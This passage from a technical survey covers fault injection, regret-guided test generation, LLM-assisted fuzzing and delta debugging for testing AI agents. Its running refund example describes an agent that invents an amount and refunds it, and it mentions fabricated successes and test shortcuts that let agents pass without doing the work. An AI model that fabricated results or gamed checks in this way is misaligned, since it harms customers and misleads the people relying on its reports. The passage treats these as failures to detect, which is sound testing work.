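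A tester who changed only the model would have called Llama reckless or careful depending on the software. The effect extends to whole tasks. On the benchmark of Zhu, Ma and colleagues, putting the note in a new message raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. Woo and colleagues point out that a pass under a permanent fault there means that the model stopped, not that it completed the task. On a second set of 24 tasks, the note made no measurable difference.

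AgentChaos, a tool with 65 fault configurations, disturbs the software more directly. It alters the replies that the program receives from the model's service and leaves the tools alone, so its faults test how the program handles a damaged model reply rather than how the model handles a damaged tool result. The table shows the average drop in success, in percentage points, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

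| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

In the table, MapCoder, which passes work through a fixed series of steps, loses the most with all four models. The order of the other three systems varies by model, although the project's page claims that the ranking is always the same. A system's design still clearly matters more than which of these models it uses. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) similarly found that stronger models were not uniformly more robust, and that designs with feedback loops neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear designs collapse.

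Faults that were hard to detect did more damage than obvious ones in AgentChaos. Programs often detected server errors and timeouts and tried again, but a truncated reply looked like a normal one and passed to the next step. Truncation caused the largest drop in success, and attempts to diagnose it from the run were right only 4.3% of the time. Success fell by up to 62 points in a setting that disturbs every model reply, but that figure is harder to interpret. If every reply is an error, no program can finish the task, so the drop probably includes failures unrelated to the program's design.

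### Limiting the cost of faults

Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose a budget for the whole run. Each disturbance costs

$$c_{\text{tok}}\,|\Delta\text{tokens}|+c_{\text{hook}}\,n_{\text{hooks}}+c_{\text{mag}}\,\eta,$$

where the first term counts changes to the text the agent reads, the second counts faults such as a forced timeout, and the third measures how heavily the tester has altered a result. The three constants set the weight of each term. The search looks for the cheapest series of disturbances that makes the agent break a stated rule, with a total cost of at most *B*. Paduraru and colleagues describe the method without reporting experiments.

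Suppose each disabled call in the refund task uses one unit of the budget and *B* is 2. The smallest failing set is {P}, which uses one unit, and the next are the three breaking pairs. The search would report only faults that make the refund impossible, and the budget would exclude {O, R1, E}, which needs three units. A small change to the amount in the order might use almost none of the budget and be impossible to notice. A budget keeps disturbances modest, which helps with realism, but the tester has to check the other conditions separately.

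### Reference solvers

A run that solves a task is the most direct proof that the task is solvable. The tester can write a script, called a reference solver, that attempts the task with the same faults, tools and permissions as the agent. For the refund, the script would try each call and use the fallback if the call fails. The script needs no model, so running it on all 127 fault sets takes little compute. It would complete the refund under 26 of them.

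To show that a fault is fair, a solver must complete the task with the fault in place, using only the information available to the agent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) selected only tasks that came with a correct series of calls for the undisturbed version. That series establishes that the task makes sense, but the injected fault may block one of its calls. A script written with the knowledge that the order record is stale can go straight to the mailbox, which proves that a route exists but not that an agent could have known to take it.

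A serious objection to this method is that a solver weaker than the agent will fail at tasks the agent could solve, so the tester will discard fair tests. For example, the refund script would fail under {O, M}, but a resourceful agent might ask the customer for a copy of the receipt. The discarded fair tests are likely to be the difficult ones, which matter most for a strong agent.

For example, in one AgentFaultBench condition, the system rejects the first three attempts to write anything, but later attempts can succeed. In an early comparison, GPT-4o mini produced the right final state in none of its 96 runs under this fault, so a tester using it as the solver would have declared the task impossible. The much newer GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded at least 17 times under the same type of fault in a separate experiment. That experiment's software and resource limits differed somewhat, but the task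 was evidently solvable.

The objection rules out treating a solver's failure as proof that no route exists, but a solver's success still shows that one does. In SSCBench, He and colleagues correctly leave a case unresolved when it has no successful example. A tester can do the same by sorting fault sets into three groups: those that some solver has survived, those that provably block every route, and those that remain unresolved. Any later success moves an unresolved set into the first group, including a success by the agent under test, provided that the agent didn't just guess the right answer.

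### Regret

A solver can also help rank the faults that remain. The regret of an agent under a fault set *F* is

$$\text{regret}(F)=V^*(F)-V(F),$$

where *V*\*(*F*) is the best achievable average score under those faults and *V*(*F*) is the agent's own. Suppose a refund with a notice scores 1, an honest report scores 0.5 when the refund is impossible, and anything else scores 0. The agent's success rates are those of the earlier example with imperfect fallbacks, and it reports honestly in 60% of runs when O and M are both down.

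| Faults | Best score | Agent's score | Drop from undisturbed score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| O | 1 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| O, R1, E | 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| O, M | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Searching for the largest drop would return {O, M}, where most of the loss is unavoidable, while searching for the largest regret would return {O, R1, E}, where a better agent could have done much more. The false reports under {O, M} still count, but only by the amount the agent could have improved.

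*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced PAIRED, a method for training reinforcement-learning policies that made regret a common guide for generating tests. An adversary rewarded whenever a policy fails tends to build mazes with no way out. PAIRED trains a second policy on the same mazes and rewards the adversary for regret, estimated as the difference between the two policies' results. An impossible maze brings no reward because both policies fail.

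ACCEL, a successor by Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), makes small changes to environments with high estimated regret, much as a fuzzer mutates its seeds. But regret depends on the best achievable score, which is usually unknown, so the estimates can be poor. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the estimates used in practice correlated with the policy's success rate rather than its regret, so much of the training went to environments the policy had already mastered.

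The weak-solver objection applies here too. If GPT-4o mini were the second agent, GPT-6.1 Sol would have negative regret on the rejected writes in AgentFaultBench, and the search would avoid a test that Sol sometimes fails. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing the agent with the best score that any script, model or person has achieved under the faults. A script that always gives the same result also saves money, because only the agent then needs dozens of runs per fault set. If the solver is another language model, it also needs repeated runs, and selecting the best of several noisy scores makes the regret look larger than it is.

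## Language models that propose mutations and faults

Coverage, lineage and regret help a tester choose between candidate tests, but the tester first needs a way to produce them. Most random changes to a test are useless, which is a serious problem when each run costs dollars. A language model can help by changing a test while keeping it valid, guessing which fault would matter, and suggesting what to try next when the search has stalled.

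### Changing a test without breaking it

ChatAFL is an early example. Meng, Mirchev and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing*, built it by adding a language model to AFLNet, the fuzzer for network servers. It keeps messages valid as follows:

1. Before fuzzing starts, ChatAFL asks the model for the format of every message type in the protocol. Because the answers vary, it asks several times and keeps what most of them agree on.
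2. It checks which message types the recorded seeds lack and asks the model to insert them in suitable places.
3. During fuzzing, it usually changes only the parts of a message that the format marks as values. It sometimes mutates the whole message at random, since malformed messages can expose bugs too.

For RTSP, the video-streaming protocol that Live555 uses, part of the format for a play request is:

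```
PLAY <Value> RTSP/1.0
Session: <Value>
Range: <Value>
```

The fuzzer can change the time range while leaving the word PLAY intact. In a test with GPT-3.5, all ten real RTSP request types appeared in more than 40 of 50 answers. Two invented types appeared once each, so a majority vote would remove them.

Whole messages were harder for the model to write correctly. Live555 accepted 55% of the requests it wrote. Another 20% used functions that Live555 doesn't support, and the rest had the wrong session number because the server assigns that number and the model hadn't seen it. When the researchers supplied the number, the server accepted those messages too. A model that writes tool results for the refund agent also needs to see earlier values, such as the order number. If a result contradicts them, the agent may fail because of the contradiction rather than the intended fault.

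ChatAFL covered 47.6% more state transitions than AFLNet but only 5.8% more code. It found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, compared with three for AFLNet. These tests used text-based protocols. *APFuzz* has since used model-derived message formats for binary protocols.

### A model call for each mutation

ChatAFL needs the message formats only once, whereas *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* asks a model to mutate individual inputs. AFL++ uses the model's mutations when they arrive and its own otherwise.

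The study compared plain AFL++ with the best of four open models in 36 combinations of program, prompt and running time. Plain AFL++ covered more branches in 21 of them. The differences ranged from 5.25 percentage points in its favour to 1.54 points against it. Choosing the best model separately for each comparison biases the results towards the models.

With one of the models, Llama 3.3, about 35% of queries timed out, and typically only 70 to 80% of the answers had the required format. Calling a model can also slow fuzzing down. *FuzzPilot* (Yao, 2026) notes that AFL++ runs about 13,000 tests a second on a small parser. A model call of a tenth of a second before each test would reduce that to fewer than ten.

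This objection is weak for agents, because when a run already takes several model turns, one more call to choose its fault adds little. The decision to use a model should depend on whether it chooses better faults than other methods do.

### Suspicions as targets

FuzzingBrain V2 has language models guess where a program might break and then tries to prove each guess. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*, organise the search in five steps:

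1. A model divides the code that the fuzzer can reach into features, such as reading one part of an image file.
2. An agent reads one function at a time and records suspicious points. Each names a function, a type of error and the circumstances in which the error might occur. It describes the place in words because models often get line numbers wrong.
3. A second agent checks whether an input can reach the suspicious point and whether the program's existing checks prevent the error. It rejects a suspicion only if it is certain.
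4. A third agent writes code that generates inputs meant to cause a crash. If several attempts fail, it receives a trace showing which functions ran and where the run left the intended path.
5. A fuzzer mutates the failed inputs while the model works on its next attempt.

FuzzingBrain found 36 of 40 vulnerabilities from the final of AIxCC, a 2025 competition in automated bug-finding. The winning team had found 29, but FuzzingBrain had an advantage because it was given the combination of fuzzer and sanitizer known to expose each bug. Claude Code, a general coding agent, found 26 with the same information and up to two hours of human guidance per challenge.

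The agents recorded 1,277 suspicions. Merging duplicates left 1,030, and the second agent judged 96 of them real. The experiment cost $1,785.60, or about $50 per vulnerability found. One bug was among the rejected suspicions, but the system still found it because it also turns rejected suspicions into seeds.

Run-time feedback mattered most for the hardest bugs. Without it, the system found 28 vulnerabilities instead of 36, and 1 of the 12 hardest instead of 9. Without the fuzzer that targets suspicions, it found 19 vulnerabilities. The drop to 19 may overstate the value of mutation, because that fuzzer also runs the inputs the model writes.

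A tester might suspect that the refund agent trusts an order record without looking for earlier refunds. Confirming this would take far more evidence than one crash. At 32 runs per suspicion, testing 1,030 suspicions would take 32,960 runs. Testing 96 would take 3,072 runs, which would cost about $15,000 to $46,000. An agent tester therefore has more reason than Sheng and colleagues to filter suspicions before running anything, but would also miss more real problems if the filter is wrong.

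### Restarting a stalled search

ChatAFL also uses its model when fuzzing stalls. After 512 message sequences without a discovery, or roughly ten minutes, it gives the model the exchange so far. The model proposes a request that should move the server to another state, and ChatAFL replaces the part it was mutating with this request. When the researchers tried this from four states of an RTSP server, 69% to 89% of the proposed requests would have changed the state.

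With the message formats alone, ChatAFL reached AFLNet's 24-hour code coverage 2.0 times faster than AFLNet did. Adding the extra seeds raised the speedup to 4.6 times, and also adding the requests for stalled searches raised it to 6.1 times.

To help a fuzzer, a model needs information about what is blocking progress. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the compression library zlib. A small driver program passes the fuzzer's data to the library's compression function but never sets the optional file header, so the code that handles the header won't run, whatever data the fuzzer supplies. An earlier tool gave its model only the line that had blocked progress. FuzzAgent also reports the files, functions and branches that the tests have covered. This shows that no test has called the function that sets the header, and the model then writes a driver that makes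 the necessary calls in the right order.

On 20 libraries, FuzzAgent covered 45.1% more branches than OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, where experts wrote most of the drivers. Using the language model cost $3.17 per library. A driver that misuses a library can also crash it, so FuzzAgent inspects the program's data at run time before attributing a crash to the library. Agent testers have the same problem when a model invents a tool result that the real tool could never return.

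Yao limits the damage from bad suggestions by testing each one briefly before the main search adopts it. When coverage stalls, FuzzPilot requests a "recipe" that specifies which mutations to favour and where to apply them. None of the 20 model-written recipes led to anything new in their trial runs, so FuzzPilot adopted none. These trials were a poor test of the model, because AFL++ alone had already taken about 42 minutes to reach all 269 edges that the set-up exposed.

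### Faults that fit the program

*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares faults written by language models with rule-based ones in OpenStack, a cloud platform. Both kinds are bugs inserted into the program's own code, not disturbances in its environment. The model-written faults came from two open coding models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, trained on 5,007 real Python bugs. The rule-based faults came from ProFIPy, a tool that makes fixed kinds of change, such as deleting a call or altering a parameter.

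One model-written fault was in the code that attaches a storage volume to a virtual machine. The model changed how the code handled an error that occurs after the system has acknowledged the request, so the volume looked attached but didn't work. ProFIPy can delete every call with "volume" in its name, but it would need a new rule to make this change.

The models often made broader changes than the rules did. De Rosa and colleagues don't count how many changes were too broad to be informative, but crashes at start-up give a rough indication, because a crash at that point ends the test before it can show how an error spreads. The table shows results for Nova, the service that manages virtual machines.

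| Result on Nova | ProFIPy | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service crashes at start-up | 4.3% | 28.6% | 22.7% |
| Operation reports success but the result is unusable | 30.4% | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| Effect reaches another component without stopping the whole system | 26.1% | 9.5% | 13.6% |

Each column covers only 21 to 23 faults, so the percentages are imprecise. The pattern was similar for the 20 Nova functions that all three tools altered, where ProFIPy caused one start-up crash and the two models caused six and five. None of the tools caused a start-up crash in Cinder, the storage service.

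The small rule-based changes were therefore better at producing silent errors, which matter most for an agent that might act on a false result. De Rosa and colleagues recommend limiting a model to one change at a time, using run-time results to guide further attempts, and turning useful faults into fixed rules. For example, a model might notice that the refund agent would overpay if it received an order record from before a partial refund. The tester could then make the fault repeatable by writing a rule that always returns the order as it stood before its latest refund.

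### Tests built from an agent's failures

A model can also start from a failure and propose related tests. ProbeLLM does this for questions put to a language model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, arrange the questions in a tree, where each new question grows out of an earlier one. To choose which question to build on, the search gives each candidate *v* below a question *u* the score

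$$\hat p(v)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

where *p̂*(*v*) is the share of questions derived from *v* that the model got wrong, *N* counts how often the search has used a question, and β sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose the search has used *u* 30 times and β is 0.5. A candidate with 10 failures in 20 attempts scores 0.71, while one with 2 failures in 5 attempts scores 0.81, so the search picks the less explored candidate. It then asks for either a close variation or a question on a topic unlike those already covered. It keeps only questions with answers that it can check.

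ProbeAgent extends this work to agents. Because building a test for an agent takes a lot of work, it replaces the score with a simpler rule that picks the task category with the fewest tests. With 30 tests in total and 2 in one category, the square root in the formula is already 1.3, more than the highest possible failure rate, so the exploration bonus would outweigh the failure rate anyway.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts with benchmark tasks that the agent fails and uses a model to build new versions of them. It keeps a version only if a reference solution passes it, an agent that does nothing fails it, and a separate model finds no flaw in the instructions or the outcome check. When the agent fails an accepted test, a model explains the error and builds sibling tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the subject, data or output format. For example, if an agent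 totals a table but never saves the report, a sibling might ask for a report based on a database. If the explanation is right, the agent should fail to save that report too.

Building valid tests was difficult. In 1,451 attempts, running the reference solution and the inactive agent ruled out 349 tests, and the reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common flaw, found in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Neither the reference solution nor the inactive agent tries such shortcuts, so running them doesn't reveal the flaw. The checks help show that a task is solvable and that the agent is responsible for a failure, but they don't show that a fault is realistic.

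The explanations were also less reliable than they looked. Of the 94 tested on at least three siblings, 48 recurred in none, 26 in some but fewer than two thirds, and 20 in at least two thirds. Some of the 48 may still describe real but infrequent errors. An agent that makes a mistake in 20% of runs has a 13% chance of avoiding it in nine runs (three on each of three siblings).

### Familiar and repeated suggestions

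A serious objection to all these methods is that a model keeps proposing the same faults from its training data. ChatAFL depends on the model having been trained on published protocols, but a company's private refund service may have no public description. A model prompted for ways R1 might fail will probably suggest a timeout, a rate limit and a server error, which a fixed list can already include.

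Language models can also produce duplicates. In *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing*, coverage tended to be lower where the model gave more duplicate answers, although setting the temperature to zero may have made duplicates more likely. In FuzzingBrain V2, 19% of the suspicions were duplicates, partly because agents examined overlapping code.

Measured feedback can correct some of this. Trial runs eliminate useless suggestions, and FuzzingBrain's traces clearly helped it reach difficult bugs. However, those traces helped the model pursue bugs it had already proposed rather than propose a new kind of fault. ProbeLLM addresses variety more directly by showing its model which topics it has covered, but the model still has to propose new ones.

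A tester should therefore reserve some runs for faults chosen by rule or at random. FuzzingBrain V2 does something similar by running an ordinary fuzzer in the background. Without that fuzzer, the system found 35 vulnerabilities instead of 36 and took about twice as long.

### Guessed fallbacks in a lineage search

In a lineage search, a language model can take on a more limited task, and the tester can check its answers by running the agent. A model that reads the tool descriptions could suggest the refund agent's three fallbacks before the tester injects any fault.

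If the tester adds these guesses to the search, it can start with the four breaking sets, {P}, {O, M}, {R1, R2} and {E, T}. The tester also runs {O, R1, E}, because the agent can survive it only by using all three fallbacks. If the agent survives that set and the other four break it, these five sets determine the results of all 127, under the same assumptions as before. With 32 runs per set and 32 undisturbed runs, the search takes 192 runs instead of 384.

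The saving depends on the agent using its fallbacks reliably. If each works only 85% of the time, the run with all three faults will often fail, and the tester will have to go back to testing the faults one at a time to find out why. A guess can still be useful when the agent misses a fallback. If the agent fails with O disabled, a script can try the mailbox and show whether the task was solvable.

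A wrong guess by the model can add an unnecessary fault to a test. If the model suggests that the customer's profile, C, also contains the order, the search will test {O, M, C} instead of {O, M}. The agent will fail, and the tester may report that all three faults are necessary when two are enough. Rerunning the test without the fault at C would reveal the mistake.

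## Minimal failing fault sets

Suppose a tester injects faults at O, R1, M and E in one run of the refund task, and the agent never completes the refund. Any of the 15 non-empty subsets of those faults could be enough to cause the failure, and different subsets call for different repairs. If the fault at R1 is enough, the developer should look at how the agent retries. If the faults at O and M are enough together, the agent needs a third source for the order. Longer runs are even harder to interpret, because an agent that makes 20 calls, each with a 20% chance of a fault, meets four faults on average.

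A lineage search proposes minimal fault sets from the start, so it mostly avoids including faults that the failure doesn't depend on. Testers who pick faults at random, or add them to a fuzzer's seeds, have to shrink the failing set afterwards.

### The ddmin algorithm

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this job for ordinary programs. Applied to faults, their ddmin algorithm works as follows:

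1. Split the failing set into two groups of about equal size.
2. Test each group on its own. If one still causes the failure, keep only that group and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, leave out one group at a time and test the rest. If the failure remains, drop the group that was left out and return to step 2 with the remaining groups.
4. Otherwise, split the faults into twice as many groups, or into single faults if there are too few, and return to step 2.
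5. Stop when every group is a single fault and the tester can't drop any of them.

The result is 1-minimal, which means that a set *c* causes the failure but stops causing it if the tester removes any one fault:

$$\text{test}(c)=\text{fail}\quad\text{and}\quad\text{test}(c\setminus\{\delta\})\neq\text{fail}\ \text{ for every }\delta\in c.$$

A 1-minimal set may not be the smallest possible, since removing two faults at once could still leave a failing set.

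In one case, the Mozilla browser crashed after 95 user actions, and ddmin reduced them to three. Zeller's journal submission, *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, proves that ddmin needs at most *n*² + 3*n* tests for *n* elements. If a single element is responsible and every set containing it fails, the limit is 2 log₂ *n*. For 20 faults, these limits are 460 and 8 tests.

For the refund agent, ddmin splits {O, R1, M, E} in that order. The tester stores every result, so no set needs testing twice.

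| Test | Faults | Agent | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O, R1 | Survives | |
| 2 | M, E | Survives | Split into single faults |
| 3 | O | Survives | |
| 4 | R1 | Survives | |
| 5 | M | Survives | |
| 6 | E | Survives | |
| 7 | R1, M, E | Survives | |
| 8 | O, M, E | Fails | Drop R1 |
| 9 | O, E | Survives | |
| 10 | O, M | Fails | Drop E |

The agent has already survived O and M separately, so the search ends with {O, M} after ten further tests. This saves few tests, because the original set has only 14 smaller non-empty subsets. Removing one fault at a time would have taken six tests, including the checks of O and M alone. Large groups help when a long list contains few relevant elements, as in the Mozilla case.

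ddmin also returns only one explanation. From {O, M, E, T}, it would find that the first half fails, reduce no further, and leave {E, T} undiscovered. Zeller's advice is to fix the first problem and test again.

A reduced set can also cause a different failure from the original. When Zeller fed 1,000 random characters to the text formatter nroff and accepted any crash, ddmin left only two or three of them. When he required the crash to happen at the same place in the code, more than 50 remained. If the refund agent originally paid an invented amount, a reduced set that only makes it report a missing order has not reproduced that failure. The tester should compare the kind of failure but not the exact wording, since a stricter comparison keeps more irrelevant faults.

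### Choosing what to remove

Probabilistic delta debugging starts with an estimate *pᵢ* of the chance that each fault is necessary. It then removes the group *S* with the largest expected gain,

$$|S|\prod_{i\in S}(1-p_i),$$

which is the size of the group multiplied by the chance that none of its faults matters. If the failure disappears, at least one of them was necessary, and the method raises each estimate in the group to

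$$\frac{p_i}{1-\prod_{j\in S}(1-p_j)}.$$

Suppose every fault in {O, R1, M, E} starts with an estimate of 0.4. Removing one, two or three faults has an expected gain of 0.60, 0.72 or 0.65 respectively, so the method removes two. Following the listed order, it removes O and R1, then puts them back and removes M and E. The agent survives both times, and all four estimates rise to 0.4/0.64 = 0.625. Removing one fault at a time now has the highest expected gain, and four more tests give {O, M}. This takes six tests instead of ten because the method never tests any of the four faults alone.

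Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, compared the methods on 76 programs and data files. The probabilistic method needed 52% fewer tests and took 27% less time than ddmin, and the results did not differ significantly in size. They also found that the estimates mostly act as counters that rise by a factor of about 1.58 per round. A version with plain counters did equally well.

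This method accounts for uncertainty about which faults matter, but it treats each test result as final. Once removing a single fault has made the failure disappear, the method never tries removing that fault again, so it can't guarantee a 1-minimal result. If an agent succeeds by chance in that one test, an irrelevant fault could stay in the set permanently.

### Shrinking a sequence of events

Deleting a line from a web page leaves the other lines unchanged, but removing a fault from a distributed system changes the messages that follow. Scott, Panda and colleagues (2016), in *Minimizing Faulty Executions of Distributed Systems*, therefore separate external events, such as restarts and client requests, from internal ones, the deliveries of messages between nodes. Their tool, DEMi, uses delta debugging to choose which external events to keep. For each choice, it searches for an order of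 internal messages that still triggers the bug:

1. It replays the original order and skips messages that no longer exist. It can ignore details such as sequence numbers, which change when an earlier event disappears.
2. If the bug doesn't return, it tries similar orders, in which a message of the same type may replace the original even if its contents differ.
3. When it can remove no more external events, it tries leaving internal messages undelivered.

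DEMi can also shrink the contents of external messages. In one Raft test, it reduced the list of nodes in the cluster from nine to five.

For ten bugs in a Raft implementation and the data-processing system Spark, DEMi produced event sequences 1 to 4.6 times as long as the shortest ones Scott and colleagues could build by hand, with a median of 1.6. It cut one Raft failure from 1,500 events to 40, and the external events among them from 208 to 8. When they made DEMi abandon every run that departed from the original state transitions, 1,103 events remained. This is a good reason not to require a reduced agent run to follow the recorded trajectory.

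DEMi tried 2,087 schedules for that bug in under a minute, far more than a tester could practically run with an agent. Some of DEMi's other reductions are easier to copy. For example, if the orders service was down for a whole run, the tester can check whether a fault in a single call to it has the same effect.

### When the agent fails by chance

When Scott and colleagues couldn't remove randomness, they replayed a schedule several times and counted the bug as present if any replay triggered it. This rule works for a violation that never happens without injected faults, such as a double refund, but not for the refund agent's ordinary failures, which occur in 10% of runs even without them. With five replays, the rule would flag a harmless fault set as the cause 41% of the time.

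If a fault set makes success impossible, the tester can use the opposite rule and clear a set at its first success. Suppose each fallback works 85% of the time, as in the earlier example. The agent then succeeds in at least 65% of runs under every set it can survive in the ddmin table, so the chance of five failures in a row is at most 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%. If the tester stops after five straight failures, the eight sets the agent can survive take about 11 runs in total and the two breaking sets take five each. Shrinking therefore takes about 21 runs, compared with 320 at 32 runs per set. This rule requires a reliable outcome check, because one fabricated success would clear {O, M}.

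Partial harm is much harder to shrink. The set {O, R1, E} lowers the success rate to 55.3%, and removing any one of its faults raises the rate to 65.0%. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 395 runs per condition. What counts as minimal also depends on the success rate that the tester accepts:

| Lowest acceptable success rate | Minimal failing sets within {O, R1, E} |
|---|---|
| 60% | All three faults together |
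| 70% | Each pair |
| 80% | Each single fault |

The tester therefore has to choose the threshold before shrinking, or the answer will depend on where the search happens to stop.

### When an extra fault helps

One fault can also prevent the failure that another would cause. Suppose the orders service returns a stale record, which on its own makes the agent refund too much. If R1 also returns an error, the agent might check the mailbox and find the right amount. A further fault at M would prevent that recovery.

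A tester who starts with all three faults and first removes the one at M sees the agent succeed and concludes that this fault is necessary. The tester then removes the error at R1, and the agent still fails because, without that error, it no longer checks the mailbox. The fault at M is now irrelevant, but a tester who never retries a removal will keep it. ddmin would test the stale record alone and find that it is sufficient to cause the failure.

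AgentCheck, which Mazumder and Lia published in July 2026, injects one fault at a time, so it would test O and M separately and miss combinations such as {O, M}. For a single fault, however, it makes the comparison that 1-minimality requires by running the agent with and without the fault. It replays the stored tool responses until the agent takes a different route, then passes new calls to the live tools. The tester can see where the two runs first diverge and repeat the same fault to test a proposed fix.

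One pair of runs is still weak evidence. Mazumder and Lia reran 36 scenarios with stored responses and got the same pass-or-fail results each time. But their weakest agent, based on Llama 3.3, passed five fewer of the 120 scenarios when rerun as a baseline for testing fixes. It passed eight of the ten server-error scenarios the first time and five the second.

The repeated fault also has to behave realistically. Automatic retries raised Llama's passes on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, which is a plausible fix. They did the same for refused permissions, but a real service would normally refuse the retry too.

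### Finding the agent's mistake

Suppose O and M are both down, and the agent invents an amount and refunds it. The minimal failing set is {O, M}, and restoring either service would have prevented the failure. But the agent's mistake came later, when it issued the refund without knowing the amount. If an honest report counts as acceptable and the agent gives one in 60% of such runs, its chance of an acceptable outcome is still 60% after both errors. It falls to zero only when the agent issues the refund. Possible fixes could therefore include blocking refunds that aren't backed by an order, as well as adding another source for the order.

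*FALAT* (2026) defines the second kind of answer as a minimal set of steps whose correction would recover the expected outcome. Such a set describes a repair, so it can differ in size from the fault set. Here, the failure requires two faults, but correcting one step is enough to avoid it.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, May 2026) searches for the steps responsible for an agent's failed run. For each step, it has a language model propose three corrections and then redo the steps that follow. It counts the step as responsible if any correction leads to success, and chooses the correction that changes the least text. The paper reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs on mathematics, programming and web-search tasks.

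Only the programming repairs were tested by running the corrected version. For the other 354, nearly two thirds of the total, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. In a manual check of the web-search repairs, about 86 to 91% of the clear cases were right. The model that proposed corrections was also given the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Withholding the answer lowered the success rate per proposal from 63% to 41% on one of the web-search benchmarks but made little difference on the mathematics tasks.

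CausalFlow's score also doesn't account for chance, because it includes no comparison with restarting from the same point without a correction. If such a restart succeeds 20% of the time, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three attempts will succeed, even if the corrections do nothing.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure that missing probability. They restart coding agents from successive points in a failed run, estimate the chance of success from each, and compare the results with the error steps picked by four language-model judges. For 66% of the picks, the chance of success didn't fall at the chosen step, and the judges named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. Repeated restarts are therefore worth their cost, which *TrajAudit* (2026) puts at nearly a dollar for each full run of a coding agent.

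Injected faults are hard to identify from a trace alone. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications and removed the labels from the traces. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the fault type in only 24.8% of cases. Testers who inject the faults know which ones are present, but they still have to remove faults and rerun the agent to learn which ones caused the failure.

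*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) analyses where errors entered 95 failed runs from existing collections, with no injected faults. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 88 runs, Wang and colleagues could compare the error's position with the step that people had labelled as decisive. The error came before that step in 37 runs, at the same step in 40 and after it in 11. A language model located the errors, and Wang and colleagues didn't rerun any agents, so the positions are informed guesses and the errors were not shown to be causes.

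If errors enter that early, a tester can't assume that the last fault before a failure is the one that matters. Saved prefixes would also help less with shrinking, because a restart just before the typical error has to repeat 82% of the run. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough to fix only 35 of the 95 runs, while in 56 the problem lay in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule that the agent would have followed again.

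Some failures began outside the agents' steps. In 26 of 58 runs in one collection, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and stopped the program. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the agent labeled as responsible for the failure was not the one whose request the filter had rejected.
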